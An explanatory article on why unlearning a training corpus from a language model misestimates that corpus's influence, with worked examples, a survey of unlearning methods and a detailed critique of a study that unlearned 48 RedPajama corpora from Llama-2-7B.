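# Why unlearning a training corpus does not reliably measure its influence on a language model

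## What unlearning-based ablation tries to measure

Unlearning-based ablation is a way to estimate what one source of training text contributed to a large language model. Training data usually combines several sources, such as Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and code from GitHub. Developers want to know what each source does for the finished model so they can decide what to collect, what to license and how much of each kind to include. Researchers train the finished model further so that it loses what it learned from one source, then treat the change in its test scores as that source's influence.

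An ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes without it. Here that part is the source corpus, the body of training text whose influence is in question. The direct experiment is to delete the source corpus from the training data and train a second model, the leave-out model, from scratch in the same way. The leave-out model differs from the full model only in its training data, so any difference in their scores beyond chance is an effect of the corpus. This comparison also captures indirect effects. For example, a collection of algebra texts may help a model make sense of physics papers from another source, and retraining without the algebra removes that help too. Adding up the effects of individual documents would miss much of this influence, because a model often learns something only from several documents together.

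Retraining takes a lot of compute because every corpus under study needs its own training run. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, a study of image generators, count N + 1 models for N groups of data. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, retrained a language model without each of eight datasets, but chose a model with only 125 million parameters (adjustable weights) to limit the compute needed. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, used unlearning to compare 48 corpora on a model with seven billion parameters because they judged retraining impractical. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) still treats retraining as the defining standard and as computationally intractable for large language models.

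Even the reference experiment is somewhat noisy. Two training runs on identical data produce slightly different models, so there are many possible leave-out models. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, rebuilt their retrained references for a set of small models and compared how well the rebuilt versions predicted individual facts. The differences reached 0.93 nats at the 90th percentile (nats are the units of prediction loss computed with natural logarithms). A careful leave-out score therefore averages several runs, and retraining itself cannot detect an influence smaller than the spread between runs.

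### Influence, estimate and error

Let S be a score on some benchmark, a standard set of test questions, with higher values better. The influence of a source corpus on that score is

influence = S(full) − S(leave-out).

Unlearning-based ablation puts the unlearned model in the place of the leave-out model:

estimate = S(full) − S(unlearned).

Subtracting the first line from the second cancels the full model's score and leaves

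error = estimate − influence = S(leave-out) − S(unlearned).

Murata and colleagues express the true and estimated influence as this pair of differences, but use a likelihood-based score for a generated image instead of a benchmark score. Isonuma and Titov use prediction loss, for which lower is better, so they reverse the order of subtraction. In both cases, the error depends entirely on whether the unlearned model scores the same as a leave-out model would have, and a large drop in performance from the full model is not evidence that it does.

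The unlearned model can differ from a leave-out model in two ways that distort the estimate. It may keep residual knowledge, which is information from the unlearned text that a leave-out model would not have. This raises its score and makes the estimate too small. It may also have collateral damage, a loss of ability that a leave-out model would not show, which lowers its score and makes the estimate too large. If the two effects add, the error equals the points lost to collateral damage minus the points kept through residual knowledge.

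The figures below are invented. The two columns differ only in the damage. In both, the corpus is truly worth 5 points and residual knowledge is worth 3.

| | Damage of 6 points | Damage of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 60 | 60 |
| Leave-out model | 55 | 55 |
| Residual knowledge | +3 | +3 |
| Collateral damage | −6 | −3 |
| Unlearned model | 52 | 55 |
| Estimated influence | 8 | 5 |
| True influence | 5 | 5 |

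With 6 points of damage, the estimate is too large by more than half. With 3 points, it is right only by accident, because the loss of abilities the model should have kept cancels the effect of the information it should have lost but still holds. A researcher who has not retrained the model knows only that the score fell from 60 to 52, or from 60 to 55. A score of 52 would also fit a corpus worth 2 points (with no residue and 6 points of damage) or 11 points (with 3 points of residue and no damage).

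There is little reason to expect the same error for every corpus, and unequal errors can change how the corpora rank, which is all that many decisions about data require. In *CaMU*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trace both insufficient and excessive unlearning to the information that the forgotten data share with the rest. In their example, an image classifier trained on pictures of ginger, grey and black cats has to forget the black one. Erasing everything it learned from that picture may harm its ability to recognise cats in general, but protecting that ability leaves it able to recognise the black cat. The amount of shared information differs between corpora, so the error presumably does too.

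Both errors appear in an experiment by Yang and Yeung, who taught small language models two sets of made-up facts, tried to remove one set by various methods, and compared the results with reference models retrained without that set. Some methods raised the loss on the forgotten facts far above the reference and also moved the loss on the retained facts away from it. Other unlearned models looked adequate on the training phrasings but predicted new paraphrases of the supposedly forgotten facts better than a model that had never learned them, by an average of 2.82 nats. Removing planted facts from models of under two billion parameters is very different from removing Wikipedia, but the experiment shows that residue and damage can both occur in practice.

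### The updates that produce an unlearned model

Unlearning methods start from the full model and change its weights by further training. The forget set is the text used for the unlearning updates. Most methods also use a retain set, which is other text meant to help the model keep its remaining abilities. They either train the model on this text or constrain its behaviour on it. Formal definitions take the retain set to be all the training data outside the forget set, but in practice it is a sample of that data or a substitute for it.

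Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token (a word or a piece of one). Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 10 predicts about as well as one that spreads its probability evenly over ten tokens, so higher perplexity means worse prediction. Zhao and colleagues use perplexity to decide when to stop unlearning.

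**Gradient ascent** reverses the training step. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change in the weights raises the loss fastest. Training moves the weights against it, and ascent moves them along it:

new weights = old weights + step size × gradient of the loss on forget-set text.

Gradient ascent on a text runs the optimisation backwards, in the hope of undoing what the model learned from it. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), an early application to language models, reported that gradient ascent on chosen token sequences made larger models forget them with little or no harm to general language modelling. It aimed to stop models from reciting private information, which is a much narrower task than removing what a model learned from a whole source.

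Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Negative Preference Optimization*, using a simple classifier in which the size of an example's gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct answer. Ordinary training raises p towards 1, which shrinks the gradient, but ascent lowers p towards 0, so the gradient stays near its maximum and the weights keep changing long after the model has stopped giving the answer. When they ran plain ascent on TOFU, a benchmark built from biographies of 200 fictitious authors, the model's general performance soon fell to zero and its output turned to gibberish.

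The stopping rule, the criterion that ends the updates, therefore matters a great deal. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, describe the difficulty as missing targets. Ascent should raise the loss on a forget-set example to the value it would have under the leave-out model and then stop, but that value is unknown without retraining. The right stopping point can also differ between examples, so a single run overshoots on some and undershoots on others. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) adds a theorem about ridge regression, a simple linear model, trained in two stages. Under gradient ascent, two such models that saw the same data in a different order diverge exponentially fast, and after enough steps they cannot both be close to the same retrained model. The theorem does not cover language models, but it gives a reason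 to doubt that a fixed recipe will reach the leave-out model regardless of training history.

**Ascent with a retain term** adds a counterweight:

objective to minimise = −(loss on the forget set) + λ × (loss on the retain set),

where λ sets how strongly the retain set counts. Some versions replace the retain loss with a penalty on how far the model's predictions on retain-set text move from those of the full model. Zhao and colleagues alternate instead: they run ascent until perplexity on other text rises above its original level, train on other text until it recovers, and then resume ascent.

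A retain term limits collateral damage, but it can also hide some of the corpus's influence. Suppose training on computer code helped the full model follow arguments in ordinary prose. A leave-out model, trained without the code, would then predict such prose somewhat worse. If the unlearning procedure holds the unlearned model to the full model's performance on prose, it reverses part of the decline that removing the code should cause, and the estimate of the code's influence comes out too small. The unlearned model should instead match the leave-out model on retain-set text, but the leave-out model is unavailable.

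**Negative preference optimisation** (NPO) is Zhang and colleagues' answer to the runaway behaviour of ascent. It derives from a method for training models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers; NPO drops the preferred answer and treats every forget-set text as a rejected one. With r for the ratio of the current model's probability for a text to the full model's probability, the objective to minimise is

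(2/β) × the average over the forget set of log(1 + r^β),

where β is a positive constant. Differentiating shows the relation to ascent. Each text pulls on the weights in the same direction as before, but with its pull multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1 and the multiplier is 1. With β set to 1, once the probability has dropped to a hundredth of its original value, the multiplier is about 0.02 and the text has almost stopped pulling. As β approaches zero the method turns back into plain ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than ascent does, and on TOFU it gave a better balance of forgetting and general performance. For ablation the gain is limited, because the point at which the pull fades depends on β and on the full model's probabilities. It has no connection with the loss that a leave-out model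 would show.

**Representation misdirection for unlearning** (RMU) changes a model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) designed it in *The WMDP Benchmark* to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, and called an early version CUT. One part of the objective pushes the activations on forget-set text away from their usual values and towards a chosen target. The other penalises the squared distance between old and new activations on retain-set text. RMU updates only a few layers, and *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes it as a controlled perturbation within a local window of layers. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) notes the drawback that nobody can tell from the altered weights what has been removed.

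None of these four objectives includes the leave-out model. Murata and colleagues make this point about image generators. They argue that optimizing an objective designed for deletion does not by itself target the model that retraining without the data would produce, and that anyone using unlearning for attribution has to validate it against retraining.

### Two versions of the leave-out model

"The same training without the corpus" can mean two things. In the reduced-data version, the leave-out model trains once on everything that remains, so it trains for fewer steps than the full model. In the equal-steps version, it trains for as many steps as the full model, with other text replacing the corpus.

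Isonuma and Titov's experiment illustrates the difference. In one of their settings, the full training data consist of 320,000 text sequences, processed eight per step over 40,000 steps. The web collection Pile-CC supplies 96,000 of the sequences and Wikipedia 16,000. In the reduced-data version, a model without Pile-CC trains for 28,000 steps and a model without Wikipedia for 38,000. The model without Pile-CC will tend to do worse simply because it trained less, whatever Pile-CC contains. Isonuma and Titov found that this version overstated the influence of large datasets. They adopted the equal-steps version, reasoning that developers usually have a fixed amount of computation and want to know which data to use it on.

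The choice can reverse a ranking. In another invented example, the training data includes a large web crawl and a small collection of mathematics. In the reduced-data version, the model loses 4 points without the crawl and 2 without the mathematics, so the crawl ranks as more influential. In the equal-steps version, other text fills the gap, and the loss without the crawl shrinks to 1 point because the remaining web text covers much of the same material. The loss without the mathematics stays at 2, so the mathematics now ranks higher.

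Both figures are valid, but they measure different things. The reduced-data version measures what the model would lose if a source disappeared and nobody replaced it, which a developer might want to know if a licence is being withdrawn. The equal-steps version measures a source's value relative to its replacement, so the result can be negative if the replacement is better.

An unlearned model matches neither version very well. It went through all of the original training, including the source corpus, and then some extra updates, so no steps were skipped and no other text replaced the corpus. Researchers who report a drop after unlearning as "the influence" of a corpus need to state which leave-out model they mean, because an estimate accurate for one can be very wrong for the other.

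### Contribution and absence

The question of what a corpus contributed to a model is easily confused with the question of what the model would do without the information in that corpus. The two have the same answer only when the model gets that information from the corpus alone.

The date of a well-known treaty appears in Wikipedia and in thousands of news articles, textbooks and other web pages. A model trained without Wikipedia would still learn the date, so Wikipedia's influence on the model's answer to a question about it is close to zero. If someone unlearns Wikipedia's article on the treaty so thoroughly that the model gets the date wrong, the procedure would satisfy a request to forget the treaty, but it would mismeasure Wikipedia's contribution. The lost date counts as collateral damage, because a leave-out model would have known it.

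The answers can also differ in the other direction, when a corpus contributes more than the information written in it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a model trained without authorization on worked solutions to mathematical problems. After unlearning, the model may fail on those problems but still solve many other hard ones, using a skill it acquired from the solutions. A test limited to the original problems would show complete success. In their view, whether the wider skill should survive depends on whether a model retrained without the solutions would have it.

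Much of the work on unlearning in language models aims to remove knowledge. Li and colleagues chose their forget text by topic, to cover a field of dangerous knowledge, and wanted the model's accuracy on that topic to fall close to chance. In one test, its accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, where guessing gives 25. This was a success for their purpose, but we can infer little from it about how much the biology papers in the forget set had contributed to the original 65.5 per cent. A model trained without those papers could have learned many of the answers elsewhere and scored well above chance.

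Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for procedures that aim to match a model retrained without a precisely specified set of data. Under their classification, gradient ascent and NPO suppress the likelihood of certain outputs, and RMU-type methods obscure internal representations; neither guarantees a match with retraining. A method designed for suppression might still bring a benchmark score close to the leave-out score, and Isonuma and Titov found that influences estimated by plain gradient ascent correlated, to varying degrees, with those from retraining. Measuring how close an estimate comes for a given corpus, model and test requires a leave-out model.

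## Ranking 48 training corpora by unlearning them

In an early use of unlearning-based ablation, Zhao and colleagues (2024) unlearned 48 corpora, one at a time, from Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023. They ran each resulting model on 31 benchmarks and used the changes in score to advise developers on how much of each kind of text to train on.

Most of the corpora come from RedPajama, an open recreation of the first Llama model's training data. Six are whole sources within RedPajama: the web crawl C4, GitHub, Books, arXiv, Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Another 25 are parts of those sources, namely 15 programming languages from GitHub, eight academic fields from arXiv, and two groups of StackExchange posts, one with more likes than the other. The remaining 17 are collections of solved programming problems, each about one algorithm or data structure, such as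 binary search.

### How GRACE works

Zhao and colleagues call their method GRACE, for gradient ascent with retraining. (An unrelated method with the same name, in *GRACE* (2026), selects which texts to unlearn.) For each corpus it runs as follows:

1. Sample 2,000 texts from the corpus as the forget set.
2. Sample other text from the rest of RedPajama. Use nine tenths of it for retraining and hold out one tenth, on which the original model's perplexity is the baseline.
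3. Run gradient ascent on the forget set.
4. Whenever perplexity on the held-out text rises above the baseline, stop the ascent and train normally on the other text until perplexity returns to the baseline. Each round uses 30,000 freshly sampled texts, according to the main text of the paper (an appendix gives 20,000).
5. Resume the ascent, and alternate in this way until perplexity on the target corpus reaches an endpoint.

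Zhao and colleagues use scrambled text to decide when to stop unlearning. They cut each text from the corpus into fragments of between 1 and n tokens, shuffle the fragments and rejoin them. "The derivative of a constant function is zero" might become "is zero a constant the derivative function of". They measure the original model's perplexity on the scrambled version and stop when the new model's perplexity on the intact text is equally high.

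Zhao and colleagues give two reasons for using scrambled text to set the endpoint of unlearning. Scrambling destroys the knowledge and logic in a text, so they consider the text completely forgotten when the model predicts it no better than the original model predicts the scrambled version. Scrambling also keeps the vocabulary, so the comparison allows for a field's technical terms. Earlier researchers had sometimes set the endpoint using text that resembled the target but that the model had never seen. Zhao and colleagues rejected this method because developers do not disclose how they filter their data, which makes it hard to be certain that a model has not seen a given text.

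To compare benchmarks of different difficulty, they divide each change in score by the original score. A fall from 40 to 30 and a fall from 4 to 3 both count as a 25 per cent loss.

### Influential, redundant and complementary corpora

Zhao and colleagues call a corpus "high-impact" if unlearning it lowers more than 70 per cent of the model's abilities by more than the average across all corpora. Books passes this test with 16 abilities, and GitHub and Shell (scripts for operating a computer from the command line) pass with 14 each. The paper's correlation analysis uses 19 abilities; if the same 19 apply here, 14 is the lowest number that passes. Zhao and colleagues say four corpora qualify but name only these three.

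They also conclude that mathematical reasoning depends on mathematical text and code, especially algorithms, and that code matters for understanding ordinary text. In their account, code describes relations between things abstractly, which could help a model follow the logic of prose.

To find out how corpora relate to each other, they correlated the losses across the 19 abilities for each pair:

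- "Correlated" corpora produce similar patterns of loss. The correlations among economics, quantitative finance and statistics papers are about 0.95 or higher, and Zhao and colleagues infer that these corpora can partly replace one another.
- "Complementary" corpora produce opposite patterns. Wikipedia and the less-liked StackExchange posts have a correlation of −0.58.
- "Orthogonal" corpora have a correlation near zero, as Wikipedia and arXiv do at −0.07. Zhao and colleagues take them to contribute independently and warn against leaving either out.

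Correlated losses are weak evidence that two corpora can replace each other, even if every loss accurately measures influence. If two corpora could fully replace each other, deleting either one would barely affect the model, because it would learn the same things from the other. If deleting either one substantially reduces the same abilities, the two might instead be adding to each other, and a developer would have to remove both together to find out. Collateral damage also raises the correlations, whatever the corpora contain, because any damage common to all the unlearning runs makes their patterns of loss more alike.

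Based on these results, Zhao and colleagues suggest using more of the corpora to which an ability is most sensitive, including as much broadly useful data, such as Books and GitHub, as possible, and less of highly correlated corpora. For advanced mathematics, they recommend more GitHub, StackExchange and graph algorithms, but not too much Wikipedia, SQL, R, Prolog or OWL (a language for describing concepts).

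A leave-out comparison, however, measures the value of having a corpus at all, while a developer choosing proportions needs to know the value of adding slightly more of it. A corpus can be indispensable even when it is already large enough that adding more would not help. The mathematical advice also rests on very low scores. The original model solves 3.28 per cent of the problems in MATH, the benchmark for advanced mathematics. It solves 1.08 per cent after unlearning GitHub, 2.9 after StackExchange, 2.3 after graph algorithms and 3.44 after Wikipedia. From such a low starting score, a drop of one percentage point is a loss of about 30 per cent.

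### Why the stopping rule probably overshoots

Unlearning should stop at the leave-out model's perplexity, but Zhao and colleagues' criterion for complete forgetting uses scrambled text, which sets the endpoint much higher. A model trained without Wikipedia's mathematics articles would still have learned English grammar, the usual form of an encyclopaedia article, and a good deal of mathematics from textbooks, papers and other websites. It would therefore predict an unfamiliar article on derivatives far better than the same article in shuffled pieces.

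In the study's test case, unlearning Wikipedia's mathematics articles raised perplexity on those articles from 5.60 to 28.14, an increase of 1.61 nats in loss per token. The paper gives no perplexity for comparable mathematics that the model had not seen, so the correct endpoint is unknown. The table below gives the overshoot for four assumed endpoints.

| Assumed leave-out perplexity | Rise above the original 5.60 | Final perplexity divided by leave-out perplexity | Share of the rise in loss that is overshoot |
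|---|---|---|---|
| 6.16 | 10% | 4.6 | 94% |
| 7.00 | 25% | 4.0 | 86% |
| 8.40 | 50% | 3.4 | 75% |
| 11.20 | 100% | 2.5 | 57% |

Even if removing the articles would have doubled perplexity, that would account for less than half of the rise in loss. The first two rows seem more realistic because a large web corpus contains so much other mathematics, but only a leave-out model could confirm that.

The maximum fragment length n, which Zhao and colleagues do not state, can also change the endpoint a lot, even though it has no connection to the corpus's influence. As a simplified example with invented losses, if the original model's loss is 10 nats on the first token of a fragment, which the preceding words do not help predict, and 1.7 nats on every other token, the perplexity depends on how often fragments start. With fragments of 1 to 9 tokens, the average length is 5, so one token in five starts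 a fragment. The average loss is then 3.36 nats, which is a perplexity of about 29. With fragments of 1 to 19 tokens, only one token in ten starts a fragment, and the perplexity is about 13.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, so it does not correct a badly chosen endpoint. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) reports that plain ascent makes the loss on retained text grow uncontrollably within tens of steps. GRACE's retraining rounds limit that growth, but the final loss on the forget set still depends on when the researcher stops. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) objects to the underlying premise that local gradient updates can reverse the forget set's influence. Ascent starts from the finished model's weights and does not retrace the steps by which the model learned the text, so it is not the inverse of training.

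Stopping late is also likely to do more harm to other abilities. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, proves a lower bound on this harm under stated assumptions. If moving the weights by a given distance can change a score by at most K times that distance, then lowering the score by γ requires moving them by at least γ/K. Further assumptions turn this distance into a minimum loss on other tests. The bound applies to knowledge from pretraining. Facts that researchers added by later fine-tuning can in principle be removed without any such loss, because undoing the fine-tuning restores the earlier model. Success at removing planted facts therefore does not show that a method can remove part of a pretraining corpus with as little loss.

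The overshoot probably differs between corpora, which could distort their ranking. Code is highly regular, so a good model predicts intact code easily, and shuffling may raise the perplexity of code by a larger factor than that of prose. If so, GRACE pushes the model further when it unlearns code, which alone would make code corpora look more influential. Zhao and colleagues do not report the endpoint for each corpus, so readers cannot check this.

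Georgiev and colleagues avoid a stopping rule by setting a separate target for each example. They use a statistical estimate of how outputs depend on the training data to predict what a leave-out model would output, then train the model to match that prediction. On image classifiers, this worked nearly as well as matching the true leave-out outputs. But a researcher who could reliably predict the leave-out model's outputs on a test could calculate the influence directly, without unlearning.

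### What unlearning mathematics did to other subjects

Zhao and colleagues used the mathematics run to check that GRACE removes what it should and nothing else. They measured perplexity on nine Wikipedia subjects before and after unlearning. The percentages here are calculated from their figures.

| Subject | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5.60 | 28.14 | 403% |
| Physics | 5.48 | 10.64 | 94% |
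| Chemistry | 5.47 | 7.75 | 42% |
| Biology | 5.66 | 6.97 | 23% |
| Economics | 5.51 | 6.66 | 21% |
| Psychology | 6.15 | 7.05 | 15% |
| History | 5.41 | 6.06 | 12% |
| Law | 4.69 | 5.08 | 8% |
| Linguistics | 5.85 | 5.97 | 2% |

Zhao and colleagues interpret the effect as depending on each subject's relevance to mathematics. Physics, which relies heavily on mathematics, suffers most. Chemistry, biology and economics, which have something in common with mathematics, suffer less, and psychology, history, law and linguistics are unaffected. The researchers conclude that GRACE is effective and precise.

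The order of the subjects supports part of this. If GRACE had simply made the model worse at everything, its performance on physics and linguistics would have dropped about equally. The updates evidently had a much stronger effect on text that resembles the forget set.

The claim that the last four subjects were unaffected is harder to accept. Perplexity rose by 15 per cent on psychology and 12 per cent on history, compared with 21 per cent on economics, which Zhao and colleagues count as affected. GRACE starts a round of retraining as soon as held-out perplexity rises above its original level, so rises of this size in the held-out average would have triggered one. Zhao and colleagues also listed economics as unrelated when they described the experiment, and mentioned its common ground with mathematics only when they discussed the results. They report no repeated runs, so the 2 per cent rise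 on linguistics may be noise.

Collateral damage would produce the same order. Gradient ascent on mathematics articles changes weights that the model also uses for other text, and should do the most harm to similar text. Physics articles contain equations and much of the same vocabulary, while psychology and history articles have little mathematics but share the encyclopaedic style. The retraining rounds would not necessarily repair this, because the perplexity monitored during them is averaged over a sample from all of RedPajama. That average can stay level while the model gets worse at predicting encyclopaedia articles and better at predicting other text.

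The two readings differ in how large the effects should be. A leave-out model would lack only Wikipedia's mathematics articles and would still have trained on all its physics articles. It might understand the physics slightly less well without the mathematics, but a near doubling of perplexity on the physics articles would be surprising. A 15 per cent rise on psychology would be even harder to attribute to the missing mathematics articles. The table shows that GRACE's effects depend on subject matter, but damage from unlearning probably accounts for most of their size.

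### Effects on individual tokens

In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on each token of a short piece of Python code after unlearning each of six programming languages. Unlearning Python raised the loss most. Unlearning C, C++ or Shell, which they consider structurally closer to Python, also raised it substantially, while unlearning HTML or SQL hardly changed it. For the languages other than Python, the increases were mostly on comments and on keywords that several languages use.

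They ran a similar test on a C++ program for breadth-first search, a way of exploring a network level by level. Unlearning either graph algorithms or depth-first search, a related technique, raised the loss on variable definitions and certain key terms. In the part of the program that carries out the search, unlearning graph algorithms had a much larger effect.

This is better evidence of selectivity than a single perplexity figure, because general damage would not concentrate on the tokens two languages share. The explanations for particular tokens are less secure. The loss on the word "class" rose after unlearning C++ and Shell but not after unlearning C. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the object-oriented features of C++ and Shell, but common Unix shells such as Bash do not have classes. Each of the two tests also uses only one piece of code and has no leave-out model for comparison,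 so the tests indicate which tokens are affected but not whether the size of the effect is right.

### Inconsistencies in the benchmark scores

Some results in the full score tables look like real influence. On TyDiQA, a set of questions in several languages with answers in Wikipedia, the original model scores 23.74. Unlearning Wikipedia lowers this to 7.13, the lowest score after unlearning any of the 48 corpora. Zhao and colleagues plausibly suggest that articles on the same topics in different languages help a model connect those languages.

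Other scores are difficult to explain as the effect of missing data. The table shows six benchmarks. Natural Questions contains factual questions with answers in Wikipedia. In ReCoRD, the model fills in the missing name in a news passage, and in MBPP and HumanEval it writes short Python programs. DROP tests reasoning about numbers and details in a paragraph, and BBH is a collection of hard reasoning problems.

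| Unlearned corpus | Natural Questions | ReCoRD | MBPP | HumanEval | DROP | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 19.20 | 32.65 | 17.0 | 12.80 | 30.75 | 39.18 |
| Wikipedia | 11.02 | 0.65 | 17.6 | 15.24 | 28.95 | 38.64 |
| GitHub | 1.00 | 2.76 | 14.4 | 1.22 | 30.41 | 38.00 |
| HTML | 17.26 | 33.12 | 0.8 | 14.63 | 32.01 | 39.73 |
| TeX | 11.69 | 0.76 | 12.2 | 17.07 | 29.16 | 38.03 |
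| StackExchange, all | 1.08 | 6.47 | 0.6 | 0.00 | 2.21 | 38.09 |
| StackExchange, more liked | 18.93 | 0.19 | 7.33 | 5.69 | 30.44 | 27.02 |
| StackExchange, less liked | 18.60 | 2.04 | 13.8 | 2.03 | 31.43 | 37.77 |

If these figures measured influence, GitHub would contribute more than twice as much as Wikipedia to answering questions from Wikipedia. Unlearning HTML, the markup language of web pages, reduces the model's score on one Python test almost to zero and slightly improves its score on the other. Unlearning all of StackExchange reduces the DROP score to 2.21, but unlearning either group of its posts barely changes it. The opposite happens on BBH, where unlearning the more-liked posts lowers the score by 12 points and unlearning the whole site lowers it by one. Zhao and colleagues cite the 12-point drop as evidence that the reasoning BBH tests depends heavily on high-quality StackExchange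 content, but they don't discuss the result for the whole site.

Redundancy could explain the DROP scores if each group of posts can fill in for the other, but it cannot explain the BBH scores. A more likely explanation for many of the near-zero scores is that the unlearned model stopped giving answers in the format the benchmark requires. A model that had lost its common sense would do badly on both ReCoRD and HellaSwag, which test it, but after unlearning TeX, a typesetting language, the ReCoRD score falls to 0.76 while the HellaSwag score goes from 74.0 to 74.44.

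These collapses also distort the averages used in the rankings. Zhao and colleagues combine five benchmarks into one measure of commonsense reasoning. After unlearning TeX, the average loss on the five is about 24 per cent, but it is about 5 per cent when ReCoRD is excluded.

Another problem is that the 17 algorithm collections include text written for the study. Where a collection had fewer than 2,000 examples, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, write more. Llama-2 had already been trained by then, so the true influence of that text is zero. Unlearning the collections still had large effects. HumanEval scores fell from 12.80 to 6.10 or lower in all 17 cases, and scores on the middle-school section of RACE, a reading test from school examinations, fell from 40.39 to between 28.69 and 33.08. The paper does not give the proportion of GPT-4 text in each collection, and Llama-2 may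 have learned similar solutions from elsewhere. These runs are nevertheless the basis for the claim that algorithms matter more to coding ability than particular programming languages do. They cannot measure the contribution of a training corpus, because some of the unlearned text was never in it.

### The missing retrained model

Retraining would settle many of these questions, but nobody outside Meta can properly retrain Llama-2 because Meta has not disclosed its training data. RedPajama imitates the data of the first Llama, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it may not include everything Llama-2 was trained on. An outside researcher could remove Wikipedia from RedPajama and train a new model on the rest, but that model would differ from Llama-2 in unknown ways besides the missing Wikipedia.

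Zhao and colleagues also expected their findings to carry over to larger models, reasoning that model performance follows scaling laws. These laws describe how prediction loss falls as models and datasets grow, but they do not imply that the same corpora matter most at every size. Zhao and colleagues themselves note in the study's preprint that the mix of training data affects scaling laws.

Training one model on the recommended mixture and another on the usual one could test the advice on data proportions more directly. In the preprint, Zhao and colleagues said they planned to check their suggestions in later work by training a language model from scratch. The published version moves part of the advice to an appendix and omits that sentence.

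## The text that is unlearned is not the corpus

Even with a perfect method and stopping rule, unlearning a source corpus would differ from leaving it out of the training data. As the treaty date example showed, a model trained without the corpus can still learn some of its facts from other text, but unlearning removes those facts wherever the model learned them.

The forget set is usually a small sample of the source, and no list of passages captures the style, format and skills that a model learns from the source as a whole.

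### Two corpora that share facts

In an invented example, a model answers all 100 questions on a test. It could have learned 40 of the answers only from corpus A, 30 only from corpus B, and 20 from either. The remaining 10 come from other text.

| | Questions lost by leaving the corpus out | Questions lost by erasing everything it says |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus A | 40 | 60 |
| Corpus B | 30 | 50 |
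| Sum of the two | 70 | 110 |
| A and B together | 90 | 90 |

Leaving A out of training makes the model lose the answers to only 40 questions, because B still supplies the 20 shared answers. Erasing all the information in A makes it lose 60, because the shared answers are erased as well. Neither column adds up to the 90 questions lost when both corpora are removed, because the leave-out figures omit the shared questions and the erasure figures count them twice.

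The leave-out figures are still the correct influences, but they can't be added to get the influence of both corpora together. They sum to 70 questions, but the model would lose 90 if a developer dropped both corpora. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) gives the extreme case of two copyright owners with nearly identical data. Removing either owner's data hardly changes the model, so both owners score close to zero and neither would earn royalties, even if the model depends heavily on what their data has in common.

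With only two corpora, erasure raises both figures by the same 20 questions, so A stays ahead of B. With more corpora, the overlaps can differ and the ranking can change. Suppose an encyclopaedia is the only source of 10 answers and shares another 50 with other text, while a code collection is the only source of 20 and shares 5. The model loses 10 answers if the encyclopaedia is left out of training and 20 if the code collection is left out, but it loses 60 and 25 if their contents are erased.

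Shapley values divide the whole loss among the corpora. They come from cooperative game theory, which uses them to share a group's earnings among its members. To calculate them, remove the corpora one at a time, record what each removal costs, and average over all possible orders:

| Order of removal | Cost of removing A | Cost of removing B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 40 | 50 | 90 |
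| B, then A | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 50 | 40 | 90 |

The model loses the 20 shared answers only when the second corpus is removed. Each corpus is second in half of the orders, so each gets credit for 10 of them. In general, each of k corpora that could supply an answer gets 1/k of the credit. The values therefore depend on how the data is divided into corpora. If A's owner split it into two collections that both contained the shared answers, three corpora would share the credit and A's owner would receive two thirds of it.

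The main obstacle is the amount of compute required, because an exact calculation needs a model for every combination of corpora. Six corpora have 64 combinations, and 48 have about 281 trillion. *Evaluating the Values of Sources in Transfer Learning* (2021) used Shapley values to compare whole corpora in a setting that needs much less compute, transfer learning, where a model is trained on some languages or domains and then used on another.

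Perfect erasure would give the same Shapley values in this example. Erasing A first removes the answers to 60 questions, and erasing B then removes 30 more. In the other order, erasing B removes 50 and erasing A then removes 40. The averages are again 50 for A and 40 for B. The values match only because no third source contains the shared answers. If the rest of the training data also contained them, a model trained without A and B would still learn them, but erasing A or B would still remove them. Real corpora overlap with far more text than any one study compares, and real unlearning does not erase perfectly.

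A retain set can protect shared facts, but only those that it contains or that closely resemble its text. *DUSK* (2025), an unlearning benchmark, tests whether methods keep shared facts. Each of its documents contains some facts that also appear in other documents and some that don't. An unlearning method should remove only the facts unique to the document, as retraining without that document would. Researchers can check this in *DUSK* because the benchmark was built with a known set of shared facts. Nobody has a list of which facts in Wikipedia or GitHub also appear elsewhere.

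### Copies outside the source

Text that a researcher deletes from a training set often survives there in other forms. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word from the first 25 tokens. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages and trained new models from scratch.

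The new models still completed up to 40 per cent of the deleted passages word for word. For every such passage that Liu and colleagues looked up, they found near-duplicates that the deletion had missed. They also tried a much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target passage. The models still completed about 1 per cent of the passages, and a larger share of these were simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

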